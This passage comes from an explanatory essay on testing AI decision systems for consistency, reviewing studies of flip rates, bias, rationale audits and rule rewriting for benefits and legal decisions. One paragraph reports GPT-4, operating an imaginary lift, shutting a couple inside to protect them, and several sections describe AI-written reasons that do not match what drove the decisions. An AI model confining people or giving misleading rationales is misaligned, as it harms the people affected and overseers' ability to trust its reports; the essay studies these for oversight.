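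Basu and Chakraborty also compared the rationales in all 140 flips, using a program that tests whether one text implies another. In 20% of the flips, the two rationales implied each other even though the decisions differed. They call these flips "spurious" and the other 80% "reasoned". "Reasoned" is too generous, because if only a name has changed, a new reason for the new decision doesn't make the decision any better. It may even make the problem harder to find. An overseer would notice the same reason attached to opposite outcomes, but might assume that two different reasons came from two different cases.

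Courtroom details can change decisions as well. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked 16 models to sentence defendants using facts from 1,100 Chinese judgments. They varied 65 details that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each detail, they calculated the share of judgments in which the model's output changed when the detail did. Their measure of inconsistency is a weighted average of these shares:

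inconsistency = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + w₆₅p₆₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w₆₅)

Each p is the share for one detail, and each w is the number of usable judgments for that detail. At temperature 0, the average across 15 models was over 15%, though the paper also gives a figure of around 18%.

This is far higher than most of Basu and Chakraborty's rates, but the two measures aren't comparable. A prison sentence can take many more values than a choice between two or three options, and the formula counts any change, however small. It also doesn't subtract the changes that would occur from repetition alone.

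Hu and colleagues therefore tested separately for bias, meaning a shift in a consistent direction. In 14 of the 15 models, too many case details had a statistically significant effect on sentences for chance to be a plausible explanation. Where the defendant's sex had an effect, for example, models were generally more lenient towards women. The less consistent models showed fewer biases, perhaps because random variation hid them. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step, and developers have since replaced many of them. But the newer models in the sample were no fairer than the older ones.

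### The same facts in other words

Two people with the same complaint rarely describe it the same way. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, took 1,000 complaints about financial companies from a US government database and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles without changing the facts. The styles covered every combination of two ages, three kinds of neighbourhood, two levels of education and three social classes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then decided whether each customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Jev is a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text.

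When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the decision about money differed in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and between 2.6% and 3.3% for Jev. These rates are low partly because the systems rarely awarded money. GPT-5-mini did so in 11.4% of its decisions, and awarding money at random at that rate would have made only about 20% of pairs differ. Differences were more common across all 36 styles of a complaint. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini awarded money in at least one style and refused it in at least one other.

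Hardly any of this variation consistently favoured one group. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but every gap in the rate of monetary awards was under half a percentage point. Priest estimated that consistent effects of the imagined writer explained only 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probabilities for the same complaint. Another 47% depended on which model had done the rewriting, and most of the rest on the particular paraphrase. A customer's result therefore depended much more on incidental wording than on whether she sounded educated.

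The rewriting could have accidentally changed the facts, so Priest had two other models check a sample. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the sampled rewrites for a change that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Leaving out the flagged rewrites only reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate for the sampled complaints from 5.0% to 4.7%.

He also changed some of the facts. In one version of a complaint, the bank had made a documented error that cost the customer money, and in another the customer was at fault. How often GPT-4o-mini awarded money differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two versions. Without a check like this, a low flip rate is weak evidence of consistency, because a system that denied every customer an award would have a flip rate of zero.

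Moral judgments seem more fragile. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. These models are now several generations old. When they judged the same unchanged post more than once, their verdicts differed in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%.

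Edits were more likely to flip verdicts that also varied when a model judged the same post repeatedly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 posts 15 times each and found a correlation of 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model, between how much verdicts varied and how often edits flipped them. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person.

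One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of its original question, three of the four blamed him.

Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, also changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts. An office that moves the rationale to the beginning of the answer, hoping for more careful decisions, may therefore change who gets excused.

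### How people compare

A judge shown the same file twice may remember it, so researchers can compare her decisions on similar files instead. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, comparing defendants with similar charges, ages and records. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates.

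These figures can't be read as flip rates, because the cases were similar but not identical. Two assaults can look alike in the data even though one was much more violent. On the other hand, Manchanda and colleagues removed about 18% of the cases beforehand because no simple model of the magistrate's behaviour could explain them, which probably made the magistrates look more consistent than they were. The low agreement between magistrates is still striking, because they refused release without upfront payment in 82.5% of all the cases, and two people deciding at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. Either some magistrates were much stricter than others or the compared cases were unusual.

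Experiments can match cases more closely by giving different judges different versions of one case. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction. In some versions the defendant regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he showed no remorse and ridiculed the court. Neither attitude was legally relevant. Spamann and Klöhn also varied whether an earlier decision favoured upholding the conviction or reversing it.

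The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legitimate considerations but never mentioned the defendant's character, so an overseer who read only the reasons would have missed its influence on the decisions.

Later experiments support the finding about precedent more than the one about sympathy. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports that precedent again had no effect on 299 judges from seven countries. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and, at best, weak evidence that the law mattered.

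In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. Sympathy had no significant effect this time, but precedent did. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favoured that result. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower when the precedent favoured reversal, so GPT-4o responded to precedent more than the judges did, but it still upheld most of those convictions.

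GPT-4o may have ignored sympathy partly because its input contained few cues for it. The court documents were too long for the model, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, and Posner and Saran suspect that these left out some of the subtler cues. Among newer models that could process the full documents, Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy, Llama 4 Scout responded to both, and GPT-4.1's behavior varied with the temperature setting.

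Posner and Saran also checked whether each decision matched its own stated reasons. Three of the 31 judges, about 10%, reversed the conviction although their reasoning supported upholding it. None of GPT-4o's 100 decisions contradicted its stated reasons. The judges were under time pressure, and Spamann and Klöhn treated the three decisions as slips and corrected them in their data. Even so, the result suggests that language models are good at making a reason fit the decision it accompanies.

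That is an easier test than consistency across cases. The letters in Cases A and B would both pass it, since each gives a reason that supports its outcome. GPT-4o did much worse when Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same files and settings, including the seed numbers meant to make a run reproducible. The outcome changed in 24 of the 100 runs.

If one model replaced many judges, the choice of model could matter a great deal. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment testing whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract when a better deal came along and the other party could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Each model was highly consistent with itself, but the two usually gave opposite advice.

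### Three causes of a flip

A decision can flip because of random variation, because the case is close or because the system relies on an irrelevant feature. A single matched pair can't show which of these happened, but repeated runs can help. Suppose the benefits office submits three files 100 times under each of two surnames:

| File | Excused under surname 1 | Excused under surname 2 | Chance that a single pair flips | Likely cause |
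|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | 97 | 97 | 6% | random variation |
| Evenly balanced claim | 52 | 50 | 50% | close case |
| Fairly strong claim | 90 | 60 | 42% | reliance on the surname |

If p and q are the chances of being excused under the two surnames, the chance that a single pair flips is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The evenly balanced claim flips most often, although the surname makes almost no difference to the claimant's chances. In the fairly strong claim, one surname lowers those chances by 30 percentage points, yet the decision flips less often. An overseer who only counted flips would therefore focus on the wrong claim. She also has to check whether the flips go mainly in one direction, as Hu and colleagues did when they tested for bias.

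For the strong claim, the office can run the file three times and take the majority decision. If the runs are independent, this reduces the chance of a wrongful refusal from 3% to about 0.3%. It takes more computing but requires no change to the policy or the model.

A majority vote doesn't help with the evenly balanced claim, because the result would still be close to a coin toss. Making the model always give the same answer would only hide that the office's reasons leave the outcome open, as in Marmor's example of the robbers' sentences. Someone with authority should decide such cases or set a rule for breaking ties, and the letter should make clear that the case was close. A letter that gave only "because of the earlier late claim" as the reason would mislead the claimant, even if the system gave that reason every time.

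Voting doesn't fix the surname problem either. Taking the majority of three runs would widen the gap between the two surnames from 30 percentage points to 32. The office has to withhold the surname from the system or have the developer correct the model. It should also reopen earlier refusals that the surname may have caused, which would make little sense if the flips were only noise.

Priest's attempts to fix his systems show why an overseer needs to know the cause of an inconsistency. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%. But it did not make individual decisions detectably more stable, and it reversed two of Jev's gaps. For GPT-4o-mini, taking a majority vote across three styles reduced the share of pairs with different monetary decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a drop that could be chance.

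The causes can also combine. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that small changes matter most when a case is already close, so a claimant's surname might have no effect on clear claims but still decide close ones. The office can't excuse this by saying that either outcome would have been acceptable, because a surname is a bad way to choose between acceptable outcomes.

Repeated runs would also help the office decide which letter to correct in Cases A and B. If the system nearly always refuses the file from Case A without the short delay, the delay was decisive, and the letter in Case A should have mentioned it along with the hospital stay. If the system nearly always excuses that file, the refusal in Case B was an unusual result. If the runs split evenly, the claim in Case B was close, and the letter to that claimant should have mentioned this.

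## How would an overseer test rationales for consistency?

The office can rerun the files in Cases A and B because somebody has already noticed that the two letters conflict. If it sends thousands of letters, an overseer has to find the conflicts first. She can adapt the steps from *Grayscale*, where the agency had to explain itself once the challenger had shown that two cases were alike:

1. The office records the facts, the outcome and the reason when the system makes each decision.
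2. Somebody extracts the factors from each file and each stated reason.
3. Software finds cases in which the same reason was present but the outcome differed.
4. The overseer asks for a relevant difference.
5. She tests that difference on further cases.
6. The office corrects the letter, retrains the system, reopens old decisions or accepts the difference.

### Recording the decision

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests how language models compare legal cases, represents a case as a set of factors and an outcome. That is enough to check outcomes. To check rationales, the office must also record the reason, as in Horty's reason model, and do so straight away. A reason the system writes months later, after a complaint, is like the one the Commission's lawyer offered at the hearing in *Westar*. The office should also keep the model version and its instructions, or nobody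 can rerun the case on the same system.

The record needs to include every input the system received. Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on COMPAS. Suppose the program gives a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence a risk score of 5, and a 25-year-old woman with two earlier offences a 4. The younger woman looks riskier on both counts, so her lower score seems inconsistent. But if the program also used a measure of drug problems, on which the older woman scored 8 and the younger one 4, the conflict disappears. An overseer who never saw the drug scores would have wrongly reported an inconsistency.

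### Who extracts the factors?

The easiest method is to have the system tick the relevant factors on a form when it writes the letter. But the claimant receives only the letter, which may not match the form, so someone still has to read at least a sample of the letters.

Lawyers could test rationales for consistency, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *LegalScope* (2026), two lawyers graded language models' answers about real cases. Their agreement on how well the answers identified the constraints in each case was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

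Language models are faster, but their accuracy seems to depend on the question. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compared a model with human annotators who listed the legal issues in 20 judgments. One annotator had also listed 93.3% of the model's issues, but the model found only 59.6% of that annotator's issues. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a model was about as accurate as a human annotator at extracting what the appeal court had decided about custody in French rulings. That question has only a few possible answers, so an overseer should probably ask about each listed factor separately ("Does this letter give the hospital stay as a reason?") instead of asking for a list of reasons.

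The extractor's omissions can hide real conflicts or create false ones. Two letters with opposite outcomes conflict if the reason in each is also present in the other's file. If the extractor misses the hospital stay in Case B's file, the overseer won't find the conflict with Case A. If a letter reads "because of the hospital stay and the short delay" and the extractor records only the hospital stay, the reason will seem to apply to more cases than it does, and the software may report conflicts that don't exist.

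Running the same extractor again is a poor way to catch these errors, because a model that misreads a phrase will probably misread it every time. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that when language models repeatedly checked whether answers had followed instructions, their pass or fail verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

A second model may catch more. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) needed thousands of short passages that each illustrated one of 26 factors from trade-secret law. One model wrote the passages, another labelled them independently and a third settled disagreements. A human then checked 220 passages without seeing the labels and agreed with the labels on 217. Real letters will be harder to label, because these passages were only two to four sentences long and a program that looked only at their words could tell the factors apart almost perfectly.

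The human check was blind, which matters because people may be inclined to accept a label they have already seen. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) used a similar precaution with an AI auditor. The auditor classified each stated rationale by itself before seeing another model's classification and judging whether it was correct.

An overseer can also plant errors. When Priest used two models to check whether his rewritten complaints kept the facts, he included 100 deliberate changes and trusted a checker only if it flagged at least 80% of them. A benefits overseer could similarly add letters whose factors she already knows, including some that mention a hospital stay only in passing.

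Somebody must also write the list of factors. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) had language models draw up lists from court opinions with minimal human help. The lists predicted outcomes moderately well, though not as well as factors defined by experts. The benefits office already has a list in its written rule, so it would need such a method mainly to find features that the rule's writers overlooked.

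### Finding the conflicts

The number of pairs among n decisions is

n(n − 1) / 2

so 1,000 decisions make 499,500 pairs. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than four years of full-time work. A million decisions make about 500 billion pairs, which would be expensive even for software if a language model had to read both letters in each pair.

The overseer can avoid most of this work by indexing decisions by reason. Each time the office refuses somebody who had a hospital stay, the software looks up the claimants the office excused "because of the hospital stay" and checks whether the reason for the refusal was also in their files. Identical entries need checking only once. The office's four factors allow 16 different files. If a letter can cite any combination of the factors in the file that support the decision, there are 20 possible kinds of excusal and 20 of refusal,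 so the software needs at most 400 comparisons, however many letters the office has sent. A longer list of factors allows far more kinds of decision, but the index still limits the search to decisions that share a reason.

Caputo suggests two ways of using AI to check judges, and an overseer could use both on an AI system. In one, the public would agree on a model that checks whether a decision and its reasoning are a plausible extension of the precedents. People would settle the model's principles before knowing which outcomes those principles would produce. In the other, a classification program would learn from past cases which facts led to which outcomes, then check whether a new decision fits the pattern. Caputo thinks such checks could be relatively objective because they would not be aimed at a political outcome.

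The classification program would be useful for choosing which decisions to examine, since nobody has to list the factors first. But it would treat past mistakes as part of the pattern, and it checks only outcomes, so it could pass a refusal with a bad rationale. The reasoning model checks more than outcomes, but an overseer would have to rely on it to decide which similarities matter. She would need to test it with planted errors too, especially if it came from the same developer as the system it was checking and might miss the same errors.

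### An invented audit

An overseer can search old letters to find where a system has contradicted itself, and can create matched pairs to test whether it relies on something irrelevant. The numbers in this example are invented.

An overseer takes 800 files and makes two versions of each. In 400 control pairs, the versions differ only in punctuation or a harmless synonym. In the other 400, they differ only in the claimant's surname. The decision flips in 20 control pairs (5%) and in 36 surname pairs (9%), a difference of 4 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance from one audit to another, is

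√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 400) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is roughly two standard errors either way, so the true difference plausibly lies between 0.5 and 7.5 points. If surnames had no more effect than punctuation, a gap at least this large would turn up in only about 3% of audits.

The overseer can reasonably conclude that changing the surname affects this system's decisions more than a trivial edit does. She can't be sure whether the effect is tiny or serious, and she would need more pairs to find out. Her conclusion also depends on how she ran the audit. If she made all 400 surname pairs from 50 original files, the results would not be independent, and the real uncertainty would probably be larger than it appears. If she tested 20 irrelevant features and reported only the surname, she had a better than 40% chance of finding at least one gap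 this large even if none of the features mattered. She could address this by repeating the surname test on new files.

These results don't show which individual decisions were wrong. At the control rate, about 20 of the 36 flips would have happened anyway, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 16. Even if the surname did cause a particular flip, the system may have wrongly refused one version or wrongly excused the other. To find out which, somebody has to apply the benefits rule to the file.

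Rerunning a file can help show whether it was a close case, but a few runs are not enough. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found 65 requests that a DeepSeek model approved between 25% and 75% of the time over four runs. When the researchers ran each request 34 more times, only 24 of the 65 stayed in that range.

### Sorting the flips

The rationales can help the overseer find out what went wrong. In a matched pair, both files contain the same factors, so if the two letters reach opposite outcomes and each cites a real factor for its own side, they automatically contradict each other. The useful question is how they do it. The overseer should sort the control flips as well, so that she can see what is different about the surname flips. In the invented audit, she gets these results:

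| What the letters show | Control flips | Surname flips |
|---|---|---|
| They rank the same factors in opposite orders | 15 | 18 |
| They describe a fact differently, such as whether the delay was short | 2 | 12 |
| One cites something that isn't in the file | 2 | 3 |
| One gives a reason that supports the opposite outcome | 1 | 2 |
| One mentions the surname | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 36 |

Ten of the 16 extra flips involve different descriptions of the facts. This suggests that the surname mostly affects how generously the system reads a borderline delay. If so, the office could define a short delay as 14 days or less and have ordinary software count the days. But the overseer noticed this pattern only after looking at the letters, so she should check it on new pairs before the office relies on it.

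The other rows call for different responses. Letters that rank the factors in opposite orders may come from close cases, which someone with authority has to settle. A letter that cites something not in the file is wrong whatever the outcome. *LegalScope* similarly found that answers about whether to repeat an official appraisal gave details of the appraisal that weren't in the case materials. A reason that supports the opposite outcome is the kind of slip Posner and Saran noted among the judges in the war crimes experiment.

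The surname may have affected more decisions than the one whose letter mentions it. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character, though it seemed to influence them. A system that interprets "short" more generously for some surnames could write 12 reasonable-sounding letters about delays. The overseer knows that something is wrong only because she compared the flip rate with that of the controls.

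### The objection from easy distinctions

When the overseer asks the office to explain a conflict, the office can nearly always offer some difference between the two cases. A language model can produce such distinctions faster than any judge. Marmor raises the same problem about prejudiced judges, writing that "judicial resourcefulness in distinguishing cases is almost unlimited", and concludes that the maxim is unlikely to deter them. The problem also arises without prejudice. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2022) explains that legal realists doubt that precedent really binds courts because judges can often distinguish precedents quite properly, not because they improperly ignore them.

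But an overseer can also use a distinction invented for one case to predict decisions in others. Suppose the office defends the refusal in Case B by pointing out that the delay was long. If that is the real difference, then among claimants with a hospital stay and an earlier late claim, the system should usually excuse those whose delay was short and refuse those whose delay was long. The distinction can't be used to predict decisions about people without an earlier late claim.

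The overseer can write 50 such files with different jobs, illnesses and wording, and run each through the system with a short delay and a long one. If the system excuses 45 of the 50 claimants with short delays and 6 of the 50 with long ones, the distinction predicts its decisions well. If it excuses 30 and 28, the length of the delay has almost no effect on its decisions, and the office still has to give the claimant in Case B a reason.

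An AI system can decide a hundred variations of a case in an afternoon, each in a new conversation with no access to the others. An overseer couldn't test a judge this way, because she would remember the earlier versions, realise she was being tested and perhaps adjust her answers to match her earlier ones. Marmor's objection is therefore strongest when the overseer has to wait for real cases to arrive, as courts do.

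### Cases built for the purpose

Researchers had already developed this kind of test for older AI systems. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) check that a system is accurate overall, design cases in which the answer depends on a single condition, and see how the system does on those. They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program with inputs whose correct outputs they know.

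One of their experiments repeated a 1993 study by Trevor Bench-Capon about an imaginary benefit for pensioners visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Applicants had to satisfy six conditions, including reaching pension age (60 for women and 65 for men) and living the right distance from the hospital. Small neural networks trained on 2,400 invented applications decided about 99% of new ones correctly. Steging and colleagues then tested the networks on applicants who satisfied every condition except possibly the one about age. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%, little better than guessing, and it was about 50% on a similar test of the distance condition.

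The networks had scored so well at first because ineligible applicants in the ordinary data usually failed about four conditions, so a network could reject nearly all of them without learning every condition. When Steging and colleagues trained the simplest network on applicants who failed exactly one condition, its accuracy rose to about 86% on the two special tests and fell from 99% to 96% on ordinary applications. With 50,000 training cases of the same kind, it scored at least 97% on all the tests.

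They also trained networks on 500 invented cases based on Dutch law about compensation for harm. The networks were again 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary cases. But when the harm could not legally be attributed to the person, the most complex network wrongly classified that person as responsible 87.5% of the time.

Steging and colleagues use "rationale" to mean the rule that could justify a system's decisions, such as the six conditions for the benefit. These networks didn't write letters, but an overseer of a language model that does can compare the results of such tests with the reasons in its letters. If the letters often cite the length of the delay but changing the delay hardly affects the decisions, the letters are misleading.

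Their later work made the method more practical. *Rationale discovery and explainable AI* (2021) found that standard tools for showing which features influence a decision could not fully expose a bad rule, even when they identified the right features. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023) added a fourth step, retraining the system on cases designed to correct its weaknesses and then testing it again. The 2023 paper applied this to artificial cases about the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, each described by 32 factors. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, retraining raised the score for the worst-learned issue from 93 to 98. It tended to help even when the researchers had corrupted up to about 40% of the facts in the training data. They used artificial cases because extracting the factors from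 real ones would have required legal experts.

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tests language models on puzzles about conflicting testimony. In the simplest puzzles, Alice testifies that a train is late, Bob testifies that Alice is lying, and the model must decide whether to believe that the train is late. Longer puzzles add more witnesses who accuse each other. On a set with up to 25 arguments, GPT-4o-mini answered 54% correctly, while answering yes every time would have scored 52%. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because software generates new puzzles from lists of names and statements, so a model can't pass by memorising old ones. An overseer could generate benefits claims in the same way.

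### When testing a distinction fails

An overseer can't test a vague distinction. If the office replies that Case B was different "in all the circumstances", no set of files could prove it wrong, so she should treat the reply as a failure to give a reason.

If the overseer includes the distinction in the conversation, the system may simply follow it, as GPT-4 Turbo did when researchers showed it explanations it had given earlier. The test would then show that the system can follow an instruction about delays, but not that delays explained its decision in Case B. She therefore has to run the test files with the original instructions and model version.

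The hardest problem is a system that can keep adding finer distinctions. Suppose the test shows that delays don't explain the refusal, and the office replies that it refused because of a long delay combined with a hospital stay of less than a week. When that fails too, it adds that the claimant lived with another adult. With 20 yes-or-no features, it can describe more than a million different files, enough to give every claimant her own rule. Those rules could fit every past decision without limiting how the office decides the next case.

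New test cases help, because a rule made up to fit old decisions will often fail on them. But the system might actually follow a very complicated rule, in which case it would pass. The overseer would then have to object that the extra features in that rule are irrelevant, which she can only do by relying on the benefits rule.

She could accept only distinctions based on the factors listed in the rule, and require a supervisor to approve any addition. This would stop most evasion, but it would also slow down good distinctions, such as one for a claimant whose post office had flooded. She also can't simply ban added features, because some are real inputs, like the drug score in the COMPAS example. That score removed an apparent conflict just as an evasive distinction would, but the program would have used it before anyone complained, and a complete record would show this.

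An overseer can also count the distinctions. If the office has needed three new ones in its last 10,000 decisions, it probably has a policy with a few exceptions. But the stated reasons have little effect on the decisions if the office needs a new distinction for every second conflict.

### Acting on the result

The remedy depends on which part of the decision failed. If the outcome was right but the letter gave the wrong reason, the office can send a corrected letter. It should also update the index, or the software will keep comparing new decisions with a reason the office has withdrawn.

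If the system relies on the wrong feature, correcting individual letters won't help. The office can withhold the feature or change the instructions, and a developer can retrain the model. The overseer should then test the system again on files that weren't used for the fix, because it may have learned only how to pass the old test.

Reopening decisions is expensive, but the office can use the records to narrow the search. In the invented audit, the surname seemed to matter mostly when the system had to judge whether a delay was short. If further tests confirm this, the office could begin with refusals in which the delay was close to 14 days. A person should decide these claims again under the written rule, since the audit can't show which of them the surname affected.

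Sometimes the office can accept the difference. Two claims may have been so close that either outcome was reasonable, or a supervisor may decide that a new distinction should be added to the rule. In the second case, the office should record the distinction, apply it to later claimants, and check whether anyone it has already refused would have benefited.

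## Do precedents or clearer rules make AI decisions more consistent?

An overseer who tests letters for consistency finds contradictions after claimants have received the letters. The office would rather prevent the contradictions, and it might start with its written rule. That rule doesn't rank a hospital stay against an earlier late claim, so the system could rank them one way in Case A and the opposite way in Case B.

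### Where written principles stop

Companies that train language models have the same problem on a larger scale. They often train a model on examples in which an annotator, a person or another model, has picked the better of two responses. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model makes this choice by applying a principle drawn at random from a written list.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study how much freedom annotators have in choosing between responses. In one example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. A response could aim to describe the possible causes accurately, send her to a doctor or avoid alarming her, and annotators who rank these aims differently will prefer different responses.

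Pairs of responses fall into three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In a conflict, different principles favour different responses. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either. Annotators have to use their own judgment in cases of conflict or indifference.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, to two public datasets in which people chose between two responses. They used GPT-4o to label which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, people still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Nobody had asked the annotators to apply these principles,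 and a "consensus" can mean that GPT-4o labelled one principle as favouring a response and the other 20 as neutral.

When two principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often each annotator sided with one over the other, then used the counts to rank all the principles. They measured the difference between two annotators' rankings as the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders. On Anthropic's dataset, two programs trained to imitate human scoring of responses differed from the human ranking on 14% and 21% of pairs. Two language models trained on those programs' scores differed from the human ranking on 71% and 44% of pairs, slightly more than before that training. Among commercial models, the figures were 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.

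Developers have since replaced these models, and all the figures depend on GPT-4o's reading of the principles. But the basic problem applies to any model, because whoever applies an unranked list of principles has to rank them.

### Rewriting the rules

Ambiguous wording leaves room for inconsistency too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. After passengers mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift to protect them. When the researchers added that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good.

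They then adapted 56 rules from the list that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models, and asked five open models whether responses in real users' conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

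He and colleagues measure disagreement with entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is

D = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

where p is the share of interpreters who think the response complies and q is the share who think it doesn't. D is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. If one interpreter out of 12 disagrees with the rest, D is about 0.41.

One remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and tell every model how to interpret it. The researchers wrote 12 such instructions, based on the principles lawyers use to interpret statutes. One favours a narrow reading of the text, and another a broad reading that serves the rule's purpose. They tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Models with no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule, but which instructions helped varied from rule to rule. Many reduced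 disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. Here a single model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction, and a second model proposed new wordings after seeing examples that had caused disagreement. In the simpler version, the second model proposed ten wordings in each round, and the software kept whichever produced the least disagreement. In the other version, the researchers trained the second model with a reward for agreement and for staying close to the original text. Both worked well on 5,000 new conversations. These are three of the five rules they rewrote, in shortened form:

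| Original: the response must... | Rewritten: the response must... | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture | not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy | not infringe upon anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Disagreement on the last rule fell from about the level we would see if one reading in 12 differed from the rest in every conversation. By the end, it was about what we would see if that happened in only one conversation in 12.

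Seven people checked the rewrites, and most found no substantial change in meaning. But the rule about torture became weaker. A soup recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it satisfies the new rule but breaks the old one if you read that literally. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, so this ambiguity may have caused much of the original disagreement. The rewrite removed it by choosing one of the two meanings. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a rule that everybody reads the same way may still not do what its author intended.

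Besides defining a short delay, the benefits office could amend its rule so that a hospital stay outweighs an earlier late claim. This ranking would have prevented the conflict between Cases A and B. But someone with authority has to choose it, because the opposite ranking would reduce disagreement just as much.

### Deciding by past cases

Nobody can write a rule that anticipates every claim, so some researchers have turned to past decisions. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed building a collection of cases to guide AI systems. The researchers started with questions from a Reddit forum for legal advice, including one from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. In six workshops, 20 legal experts named the features that would change how an AI system should respond, such as whether any of the users were children. A language model then wrote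 variations of each question that differed in those features. Under the proposal, members of the public would judge which kinds of response were appropriate, from refusing to answer to giving specific advice.

Feng and colleagues didn't test whether such a collection makes a model more consistent. One advantage of their design, though, is that experts decide which differences matter before anyone judges the cases.

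Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a simpler method with three steps:

1. Software finds the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. The new case gets the most common outcome among the chosen precedents. If there is a tie, the closest case decides.

They used this method to moderate comments in three Reddit communities and to rate how toxic posts would seem to two groups of people. Compared with applying written guidelines, the method raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points and people's accuracy by 16 to 23.3 points in four of the five groups. Neither improved significantly in the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict.

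The method worked in those four groups only when the precedents were binding. Participants' own verdicts after reviewing the same past cases were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines. The pattern reversed in the fifth group, where participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on the guidelines.

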